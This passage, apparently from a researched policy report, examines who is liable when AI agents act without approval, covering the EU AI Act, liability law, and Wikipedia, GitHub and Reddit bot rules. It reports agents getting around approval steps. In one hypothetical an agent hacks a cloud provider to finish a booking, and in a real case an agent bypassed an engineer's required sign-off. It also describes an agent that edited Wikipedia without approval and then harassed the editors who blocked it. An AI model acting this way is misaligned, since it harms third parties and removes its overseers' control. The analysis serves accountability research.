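The oversight duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Baum and colleagues quote the main abilities these people must have: to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

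Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do the job, and it must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A large company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

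For a high-risk agent, this would settle which of six employees should be watching, because their employer would have to name someone.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so its general rules for AI systems apply to them. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

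Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications, reject weak candidates and book interviews with the rest. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the agent is high-risk even if someone watches it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. Human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk classification.

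A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format, but not for one that profiles people. The provider also can't split the hiring agent into smaller agents and claim an exemption for each, because the European Commission would assess them as a whole.

Many agents are sold as able to do almost anything. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes uses like hiring. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider does exclude hiring and a customer uses the agent for it anyway, the customer can take on the provider's duties as well. The guidelines would not bind the courts even in their final version.

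None of the uses in the food blog, the Davos negotiation or the attack on Shambaugh is on the list. Anyone who runs an agent for purely personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act. However, the Act has transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content, which have applied since August 2026.

The high-risk rules were also due to start then, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

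European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies still have no official standard for overseeing an agent.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify the grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start. This period generally lasts until the system's design changes significantly, so it may be short for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

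### Would watching be enough?

Article 14 suits watch-only oversight fairly well, since it lists monitoring, overriding and stopping but not approving. In the Act, legislators required something like pre-approval for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, but not for hiring or any other use. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

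But the oversight has to be effective. If the hiring agent rejects 300 people at 2 a.m. and fills every interview slot by 2:05, a person with a screen and a stop button has everything the article lists but no time to use it.

Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to an agent's actions is not effective enough by itself. They think the Act leaves room for their "normative agenda", the instructions and limits that an operator writes beforehand and revises after reviewing the record. The provider would have to build an agent that can follow an agenda, and the deployer would have to write one. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification of the system, which would give the deployer a provider's duties. That would be odd, because it would penalise the most careful operators.

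*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of what an agent can do to the outside world, which systems and data it connects to, and whom it affects. This inventory would also help a deployer decide where watching is enough. For example, the employer could let its agent book interviews while someone watches, since the employer can cancel an interview, but hold every rejection for a day.

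### Stricter rules for decisions about people

Use of the hiring agent must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

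Europe's data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it actually considers the relevant information. Someone who watches rejections scroll past may have the authority but hasn't considered any of them, so each rejection is probably still solely automated. The same arrangement could therefore comply with the AI Act but violate the GDPR.

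Approving each decision doesn't necessarily solve this. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An employer who approves whatever the agent recommends could have the same problem.

Singapore relies on voluntary guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, define when a human must approve its actions, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. According to a policy brief by Nugteren for the Canadian research institute Mila, the framework also notes that one agent's mistakes can quickly spread to others. The lawyers in a working group convened by IMDA, the government agency that issued the framework, describe a similar compromise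 in which people would monitor routine, low-risk tasks and deal with exceptions, but would authorise significant decisions themselves.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court, because courts consider guidance from policymakers when they decide what reasonable care requires (Interface, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, 2025).

### "The AI did it on its own"

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out an argument like Air Canada's that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

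The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, because the law doesn't itself make anyone liable. The defendant can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else shares the fault. If Shambaugh sued in California, MJ Rathbun's operator could not escape liability by arguing that the agent wrote the attack by itself, but could argue that no agent was known to have done this before or that the company behind the model was partly to blame.

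A defendant who is barred from arguing that the agent acted alone can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The two arguments can use many of the same facts, and a clever defendant will try to recast the first as the second. The foreseeability argument is harder to win because it leads to questions about what permissions the defendant gave, what warnings they had read, and what the agent had done before. An operator who has been watching may have seen earlier signs of trouble, which would weaken the argument further.

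AB 316 also doesn't tell a court how to divide the fault between an operator and a developer.

### When is an agent a defective product?

A person injured by an agent can sue its developer for negligence, but then has to show what the developer did wrong inside a system that outsiders can't inspect. Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means that the maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

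The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under the Directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. A developer therefore can't defend an unsafe agent merely by arguing that agents are unpredictable.

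An operator's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes an injured outsider. The maker pays in full and can then try to recover some of the money from the operator under national law. If the careless operator is injured, a court can reduce or refuse her compensation.

The Directive helps much less with the harms that online agents usually cause. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under it, and only for certain losses.

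| Loss | Example | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | An agent turns off the heating in an elderly man's home | Yes |
| Damage to property | The pipes in his home freeze and burst | Yes, unless he uses the property only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless they use the data for work |
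| Purely financial loss | An agent agrees to a $31,000 sponsorship | No |
| Loss of privacy or reputation | An agent leaks a diary or publishes a false accusation | Not for that loss alone |

Under the Directive, neither the restaurant owner accused of forging a certificate nor Shambaugh would get anything for the damage to his reputation. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and this may exclude OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

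To help people with claims outside the Directive, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did, and it would have covered claims against operators as well as developers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Anyone in the EU whom an agent defames still depends on national law, which differs among the 27 member countries.

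### Alice's agent breaks in while she sleeps

IMDA's working group compared negligence with strict liability by applying both to an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent sold by Company Y. She gives it a link to a document, stored by cloud company Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

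She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers instead. Z has more downtime and loses money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

The agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, shows that the agent recognised the break-in as a high-impact step that called for asking Alice. It concluded that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

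Alice had asked for pre-approval, but nothing enforced it. Her instruction was only one of the model's inputs, and others, including the deadline, could outweigh it. A setting that locked the agent out of certain actions until she answered would have been harder to ignore, but an agent may get around even that. The working group also heard about a real agent that fixed a fault in a company's software. The head of engineering had to authorise the release of the fix but was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval and released it.

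The group listed what each party in Alice's case controlled and what it could reasonably have done.

| Party | What it controls | Reasonable precautions | Main difficulty in blaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and limits on the model's behaviour | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose known gaps | It knows little about how others will use the model |
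| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in a browser | Perhaps block sites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval features | Test for unsafe acts, build in human oversight, disclose remaining risks | It may owe no duty of care to strangers |
| Alice | Her instructions, the data she shares, and whether she watches | Tell the agent to ask first, and monitor it | She did the first, and was asleep for the second |
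| Z | Its own security | Meet industry standards, and perhaps guard against agents | It did meet industry standards, and it is a victim |

### Negligence could leave the victims with nothing

Z and its customers would first struggle to show that anyone owed them a duty of care. Harm to somebody was foreseeable, but Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties. IMDA's group doubted that Y had one with every stranger its agent might affect. The standard of care is also unsettled. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". Requiring such a person to monitor a general-purpose agent constantly would be a large burden and would remove most of the reason for having the agent.

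Causation is also hard to establish. If the agent read Alice's instruction and disregarded it, a better instruction might have made no difference, which would help her defence. But a court would have to decide how far to trust the agent's chain of thought as evidence of this, because a chain of thought isn't a reliable record of why a model acted.

The members also disagreed about whether the harm was too remote. Some thought hacking a cloud company was an abnormal escalation for an agent that books classes. Others replied that everyone involved already knew agents could behave unexpectedly. Anthropic's later reports of break-ins by its own models favour the second view.

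The group accepted that every party might have taken reasonable care and the break-in might still have happened. In that case, a negligence claim fails and the victims bear the loss.

Strict liability would avoid much of this. In one version the group considered, the model developer, Company Y and any deployer would all be liable from the start, so Z could claim from any of them. They would then argue among themselves over each one's share, which would depend partly on how much control each had. To spare victims a long wait, the law could name one company to pay first and recover the money from the others later.

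Some members compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escape of water in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The case made landowners liable for dangerous things that escape from their land, even if they weren't careless. Other members didn't want to call agents dangerous. They also worried that a company could face unlimited claims, since harm from an agent can spread much further than water from a reservoir.

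The group therefore considered narrower versions of strict liability, such as ones that applied only to high-risk uses, capped the amount, or covered only people within one or two steps of the agent. With a one-step limit, Z could presumably claim, but its customers might not be able to.

### Should developers pay more as agents become more autonomous?

Interface thinks responsibility should follow control. It proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, based partly on British law for self-driving cars. At the first two levels, the user supervises closely and remains mostly liable. Responsibility starts to move to the developers at the third and fourth levels, and they bear most of it at the fifth. This shift would give developers a reason to build activity dashboards, approval steps for risky actions and emergency stops.

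The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. Alice would have less reason to limit her agent if Y had to pay for any harm it caused. IMDA's group also worried that strict liability would discourage careful developers by treating them the same as careless ones.

The worry about developers seems weaker than the one about users, because a careful developer causes fewer accidents and so pays less. Suppose, using invented figures, that Y's agents cause ten break-ins a year and each costs outsiders $50,000. A safeguard costing $150,000 a year would halve the break-ins. Under strict liability, Y would pay $500,000 a year without the safeguard and $400,000 with it, including its cost, so Y would install it. Under negligence, if victims could prove fault in only one case in five, Y would pay $100,000 a year without the safeguard, which is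 less than the safeguard costs, so Y would leave it out.

The worry about users is more serious for watch-only oversight. An operator could reduce her share of liability by turning off the approval prompts, just as she could under vicarious liability by controlling her agent less. British law avoids this problem for cars because a driver can't declare a car safe to leave unmonitored, but an operator can do the equivalent for an agent by changing its settings.

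A better question is who chose the level of autonomy. A developer should bear more responsibility for the results if it ships an agent that acts without approval by default, as Anthropic now does with Claude Code on several plans, and so should an operator who removes a safeguard after a clear warning. Watch-only oversight probably belongs somewhere in the middle of Interface's scale, where responsibility is only starting to shift, so the level alone does little to help a court assign liability.

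### Disclaimers and insurance

Developers can also try to pass responsibility on by contract. Company Y's terms make users responsible for what the agent does and warn that it "may sometimes take unexpected actions". Z and its customers never agreed to those terms. IMDA's group still thought a disclaimer might affect whether Y owed a duty of care, or how far that duty went.

Alice faces the larger danger because, if the model developer disclaims responsibility to Y and Y disclaims it to Alice, she is left with a risk she can neither assess nor control. A warning that agents are unpredictable doesn't help her decide which precautions to take. The group thought developers should describe an agent's limits in language users can understand, and should not exaggerate its reliability and then rely on a broad disclaimer.

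Some laws already limit disclaimers of liability. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. It can exclude liability for other losses it negligently causes only if the term is reasonable. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't let makers exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract.

An operator who bears the risk may no longer be insured against it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a business's general liability policy when the harm arises from generative AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted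 a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI risks, but an operator has to know she needs it. The food writer might reasonably assume her business policy covers libel. If her insurer added one of Verisk's exclusions when she last renewed, the restaurant owner could win his case against her and still collect only what she can afford to pay.

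## What online platforms require of people who run bots

Websites had to decide who is responsible for an unsupervised program long before courts considered AI agents. Volunteers have run bots on Wikipedia since 2002, for work such as undoing vandalism and writing short articles about American towns. A platform can act much faster than a court, because it can block an account within minutes without proof of negligence.

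### Wikipedia approves the task, not the edit

The English-language Wikipedia's bot policy, written by its volunteer editors, distinguishes bots from assisted editing. In the May 2024 text, a bot is a program that, once launched, has "no further need for human decision-making". Assisted editing covers slower tools that suggest changes but "leave the actual decision up to the user". A person who uses one of these tools is as responsible for each edit as if she had typed it.

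An operator who watches an agent edit without approving the edits is running a bot rather than doing assisted editing, because the edits take effect without any decision by her. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, decides how to classify tools when the answer is unclear. The faster a tool works and the less a human does, the more likely the panel is to treat it as a bot.

The operator must get this group's approval for each task before the bot starts. Her request has to state precisely what the bot will do, and she should be an editor in good standing who has done that kind of work. The group usually allows a short trial first, during which she reviews the edits and fixes any mistakes. Once the task is approved, the bot's edits don't need individual approval. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, which people need even if they drive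 well and which doesn't entitle them to hurt anyone.

This kind of approval is a standing permission, but it is narrow, and the operator can't grant it herself. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context. Under the policy, these include spelling corrections, because no program can account for every case in which an odd spelling is right, and writing a whole article takes far more judgement than that. The community makes exceptions if the operator can show that there will be no errors, or if editors have agreed to tolerate a certain error rate, as they have for bots that undo vandalism.

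The policy is also meant to give people time to intervene. Approved bots should normally work slowly enough for others to review their edits, and by custom they need explicit permission to make more than 20 edits a minute. Even at that rate, a bot makes 1,200 edits an hour, which would take someone ten hours to check at 30 seconds each. This pace is tolerable because Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages, so other editors can undo a bad edit much later. But approval partly replaces watching, because Wikipedia's list of recent changes hides approved bots' edits unless a reader asks to see them.

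On Wikipedia, the operator remains responsible for everything the bot does, including repairing any damage. The bot's page must prominently identify her Wikipedia account. She must also answer other editors' questions promptly, or make sure that someone else will, which the policy calls "a condition of operation for all bots". She doesn't have to watch the bot and may sleep while it runs. Many bots have a stop button for anyone who finds a problem. If there is no button, an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, can block the bot's account.

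A bot's operator should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun did roughly what this rule forbids by telling the agent "you respond, dont ask me" when people commented on its work.

### The agent that chose its own articles

In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors had to apply these rules to an AI agent named Tom. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, ran Tom on OpenClaw, the same software that ran MJ Rathbun, with Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model. Jacobs told Tom to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). He thought Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent "could probably do a decent job of adding it", as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored'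 Playbook* (2026) quotes him.

The agent edited existing Wikipedia articles under the account name TomWikiAssist and wrote new ones, including one on Long Bets, a forum for wagers about the distant future, and others on two methods for making AI safer. In a blog post, *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that Jacobs had set a general direction, but that the agent had picked the specific articles and its edits had appeared without his review. He found out about the edits only when Wikipedia's editors did. Wikipedia's page histories are public, so he could have read any edit as soon as it appeared.

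On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged one that the agent had written because it read like AI writing. When they asked, the agent admitted it was an AI. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent had not applied for approval and defended this as a plausible interpretation of the rules. Malwarebytes reports that it did not apply because the approval process was slow.

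The agent also added a notice to its user page saying "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its contributions. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, calls this admirable. But nobody could make the agent keep this promise or repair an article, and under the bot policy, operators are responsible for their agents' contributions whatever the agents promise.

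One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped posting. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The decision was easy because it didn't depend on the quality of the articles. The Wikipedian judges the article on Long Bets a competent summary.

Within a week, Chaotic Enby returned to ask what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion pages, and the agent replied at length, naming the man it said was its operator. Chaotic Enby then asked whether "Bryan" had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to by itself. The editors had no evidence on this beyond the agent's own answer.

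An editor posted the string of characters again, but this time it had no effect. The agent responded with a complaint accusing that editor of harassment and describing the requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked other editors to file it. An administrator then removed its access to its discussion page too.

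According to The Wikipedian, the editor whom the agent had accused looked through its code on GitHub and found evidence that the operator, Jacobs, had changed the code between the two attempts to silence the agent. If that is right, Jacobs was doing more than watching by then, and he could have stopped the agent while he was working on it. But the agent kept arguing with the people who had blocked it.

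The agent then complained on its blog and on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Jacobs confirmed to 404 Media, which published *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that he was the operator. He also told the site that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, although journalists treated the posts as a sign of its independence. He called the block an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to identify him.

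The agent's account of who made which decisions is weak evidence, like MJ Rathbun's posts about itself, and Jacobs may have suggested that the agent write it. This matters less here than in the Matplotlib case because Wikipedia's rules made Jacobs responsible whether he or the agent chose the articles. The editors had trouble finding and reaching him, which an approval request would have solved at the start.

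He probably would not have got approval, though, because a request has to describe the task precisely, and "contribute to whatever you find interesting" doesn't. Wikipedia's system suits programs that do one thing repeatedly, whereas the main attraction of an AI agent is that nobody has to specify its work in that much detail.

### Banning the text instead

When TomWikiAssist started editing, Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 its editors adopted a broader guideline, under which "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents.) There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own, and they may use one to help with translation.

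Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the guideline and overwhelmingly supported it. The editor who proposed it worried about scale as well as quality: "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day." The ban was still in force in October, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

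For article text, a person breaks this rule whether they only watch the agent or read and approve every paragraph before it is posted. The rule is simple to apply once editors know that a model wrote the text, because they don't need to ask how closely anyone supervised the agent.

But it gives people who run agents a reason to hide them. TomWikiAssist confirmed that it was an AI when editors asked, and they blocked it. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and disguised its location by routing its traffic through home internet connections. Editors caught that one too, but The Wikipedian points out that an agent can imitate a human editor's pace, and one that did so quietly would be much harder to find.

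### A human behind every account

GitHub hosts too many projects to examine what each bot is for, so its terms of service make a human responsible for each one. Under the version effective from 27 April 2026, an agent may not register itself. A human may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks by accepting the terms on its behalf and giving a valid email address, and that human "is responsible for its actions". Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible". GitHub had similar rules for years before MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh.

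Under GitHub's terms, the owner is equally responsible for an action whether she approved it, watched it happen or wasn't watching. This resembles vicarious liability, but the owner's promise is to GitHub, so someone the agent harms probably can't sue to enforce it.

The terms mostly protect GitHub. If someone sues GitHub over what an agent did, the agent's owner has to cover GitHub's costs. Users also agree to release GitHub from claims arising from their disputes with one another. Shambaugh manages code there, so he has presumably agreed to this too. In its summary of that clause, GitHub tells users who harm someone that "we will not be involved".

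Projects on GitHub can add stricter rules. Matplotlib's required a human who could show that they understood the code. Bitcoin Core's *doc* (2026), a proposed AI policy for the main software behind the cryptocurrency Bitcoin, would welcome AI tools but expect contributors "to be responsible for any code they publish". Maintainers would remain responsible for whatever they released. One reviewer wanted to drop that passage, and the draft was still under discussion in May 2026.

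Open-source projects have a safeguard that Wikipedia lacks, because a maintainer normally has to accept a stranger's code before it becomes part of the project. An operator who only watches her agent is therefore relying on someone else to approve its code in advance. This requirement kept MJ Rathbun's code out of Matplotlib, but the agent didn't need anyone's approval to attack Shambaugh. The safeguard also burdens volunteers, who must read whatever other people's agents send them.

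The discussion site Reddit concentrates on telling users which accounts are automated. Since 31 March 2026, the profiles of permitted bots have carried an "[App]" label, with a separate version for bots built on Reddit's own developer platform. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit labels some accounts it has identified itself and asks developers to register the rest, partly so that it can contact them. Reddit also encourages people to keep a bot's account separate from their own.

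Reddit may ask an unlabelled account that behaves like a bot, for example by posting too fast, to confirm that a human is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. According to its announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, the company wants to know that there is a person, "not who that person is". One method it favours is the passkey, a way of signing in that usually involves a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Reddit concedes that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something".

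Passing a fingerprint check is very weak evidence of oversight. The food writer could touch the sensor once, hand the account back to her agent and go to bed. The check would show that she existed, but not that she had read any of the agent's posts or would read the next one.

Twitter, now called X, took another approach in 2022 with an optional label that names the human-run account behind a bot. People who see the bot then know which account to complain to, though the person who runs that account may still be anonymous.

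| | Who answers | Can others identify the operator? | Approval of the task beforehand | Must the operator be available? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, bots | The operator, who must also repair damage | Yes, by Wikipedia account but not necessarily by name | Yes, for each task | Yes, to answer messages | Block, loss of approval, possible penalties for the operator |
| Wikipedia, assisted editing | The editor, for each edit | By Wikipedia account | Only for some large-scale work | She decides on each edit | Block |
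| GitHub, machine accounts | The human who owns the account | Not necessarily. GitHub needs an email address, and a real name is optional on a free account | No | No | Removal of content, suspension or closure |
| Reddit, labelled apps | Reddit's contact is whoever registered the app | Others see that it is a bot, not who runs it | Registration, mainly for labelling and contact | Should be contactable | Restrictions or removal |

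Wikipedia's bot rules come closest to a complete system for an operator who doesn't approve individual actions. They limit what the bot may do, require it to be tested first, and make somebody answerable for it. They also require a lot of unpaid work from volunteers, so a platform with millions of agents couldn't easily copy them. GitHub's rule takes almost no work to run, but it does little until something has gone wrong.

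### What blocking an account can't do

To seek approval, an operator must also know which platforms her agent will use. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that agents it believed OpenAI was running had edited its sites without the required disclosure and approval. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that some of the edits were apparently attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The agents also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking service. Almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its data.

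The damage was therefore small, but the foundation had to discover it by investigating on its own. If OpenAI didn't intend its agents to edit Wikipedia, it could hardly have asked for approval. It could have disclosed the edits promptly afterwards, but it had a poor record of disclosure. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a small German wiki until Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026).

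Even when a platform finds an offending account, blocking it only prevents further harm through that account. If the food writer's blog host closes her blog, the restaurant owner gets no money for the customers he lost, and the copy of the review on another site stays up. Closing an account can also destroy evidence the victim needs. Unless the law requires otherwise, GitHub deletes the profile and stored files of a closed account within 90 days, although some data may survive in backups. Someone who wants to sue may need to save the evidence before asking the platform to remove it.

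A block deters people more when they have more to lose. Only Wikipedia editors in good standing are supposed to get approval for a bot, so they risk their reputation when they run one. An editor with ten years of contributions would hate to lose that standing. Jacobs had little to lose if TomWikiAssist was blocked, because it was a new account, and the operator of an anonymous agent can open another account the next day.

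Requiring operators to identify themselves would address this, but it would conflict with rules that protect privacy. Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, often for good reasons, such as writing about governments that might punish them. Wikipedia forbids revealing an editor's real identity without consent. When TomWikiAssist named Jacobs, editors did not know whether the agent had broken that rule, who would be responsible if it had, or whether the name was correct.

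The agent's statement about who ran it was correct, but editors couldn't have known that. An agent can invent a name as easily as it can invent a source, or it can pick up the name of someone who only worked on its code. Editors who acted on a wrong name could have directed a lot of anger at the wrong person. An agent's statement about who runs it is therefore a poor substitute for registration by the operator.

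A platform could instead verify the operator's identity and reveal it only under a court order. An injured person could then find someone to sue, while other users would see only a pseudonym. GitHub can disclose only what it has, which for a free account may be little more than an email address and some technical records. But a file of verified identities is a target for hackers and for governments that want to find their critics. Reddit regards government ID checks as the least secure and least private verification method, and uses them where countries such as Britain and Australia require them.

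The conflict is less severe if only people who run automated accounts have to identify themselves. Dissidents could still edit by hand under a pseudonym, and would have to identify themselves to the platform only if they wanted to let an agent act unsupervised. That seems fair, given the extra harm an agent can do. But people with something to hide would claim to be typing everything themselves, so the platform would need to be able to detect when they weren't.

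## What logs must show for an outsider to tell who decided

Finding an agent's operator doesn't reveal what the operator decided. When Wikipedia's editors wanted to know whether Jacobs had told his agent to edit articles, they had only the agent's own answer. To check it they would have needed a log, a time-ordered record of instructions, permissions, agent actions and human responses. After a harmful act, an outsider needs the log to answer several questions:

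- What did the operator tell the agent to do?
- Which standing permission covered the act?
- What did the agent choose for itself?
- What did the software show the operator, and when?
- Did the operator open it?
- Could the operator still have stopped the act at that point?

Most logs record what the agent did much better than what its operator knew. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) gives a sample audit trail entry with the time, the session, the name of the action, and whether the action was about to start or had failed. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) would also record human approvals, overrides and corrections. That works when the operator must approve actions in advance, because each approval leaves a record. Under watch-only oversight, an operator who reads a draft and does nothing leaves the same record as one who never read it.

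In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes of checking a rule against a log: the agent system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. They prove that the outcome is undecidable if any field the rule needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, no matter how many events the log contains. For example, a company might require any employee who opens a draft about a real person to approve or cancel it before publication. If the log doesn't record openings, nobody can tell from it whether an employee broke the rule.

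A log for watch-only oversight needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | What it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Exact words, sender and time | Whether anyone asked for the act |
| Permission | The setting or credential in force, and who granted it | Whether the act was within bounds |
| Action | Tool used, full content, destination and result | What the agent did |
| Inputs | What the agent had read, and the model version | What the agent had to go on |
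| Display | Exact text shown to the operator, and when | What she could have known |
| Opening | Account, time, and version of the item opened | Whether she looked |
| Controls | Whether cancel, stop or undo worked, and until when | Whether she could have prevented the harm |
| Response | Approval, edit, cancellation or none | What she did about it |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends recording much of what this table lists, including the initial request, the scope of permission, the tool call and any escalation to a human. Watch-only oversight also requires the fields for display, opening and controls. The action field needs the full content because an entry like "published post 17" is of little use once someone has deleted the post.

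### One post, two logs

Suppose the food writer's blog holds each review for an hour before publishing it, and her agent writes its false review on a Thursday afternoon. Here are two invented logs of what happens.

| Time | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:02 | Operator allows publishing without approval, after a 60-minute hold | Same |
| Mon 10:05 | Operator instructs: "Two reviews a week, be frank" | Same |
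| Thu 14:04 | Agent reads one forum thread about a restaurant | Same |
| Thu 14:10 | Agent saves draft 17, which accuses the owner of forging a certificate | Same |
| Thu 14:10 | Blog notifies operator: "Draft 17 will publish at 15:10" | Same |
| Thu 14:26 | | Operator opens draft 17, cancel button working |
| Thu 14:29 | | Operator closes draft 17 |
| Thu 15:10 | Blog publishes draft 17, opened 0 times | Blog publishes draft 17, opened once |
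| Thu 19:40 | Operator opens the post and deletes it | Same |

The public can read the same review for the same four and a half hours, but in log B the operator had the accusation on her screen and closed it when she still had 41 minutes to cancel.

Yao would have a court use the log to answer four questions, and the answers are the same in both cases. A human set an overall goal of two frank reviews a week. A chain of steps leads from that goal to the harmful act, since the agent read about a restaurant, wrote a review and published it. The agent had permission to publish. It also took a high-risk step without confirmation, because opening a draft isn't confirming it. Yao's rule therefore classifies both cases as a bad method of pursuing the operator's goal, not a frolic.

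That is a reasonable result for a test of what the agent did. But Yao also makes the operator's fault depend partly on whether she ignored warning signs, and only the entries at 14:26 and 14:29 are relevant to that. A court would need to ask a fifth question, whether a human saw the harmful content while she could still stop it.

Log B shows that she had a fair chance to notice a serious accusation about a real person, because three minutes is long enough to read the review. It doesn't prove that she knew the review was false, since she may have put the phone down or thought the accusation was true. The log also has to identify the version she opened, because if the agent had rewritten the draft at 14:50, it would be doubtful that she had a fair chance to notice the accusation.

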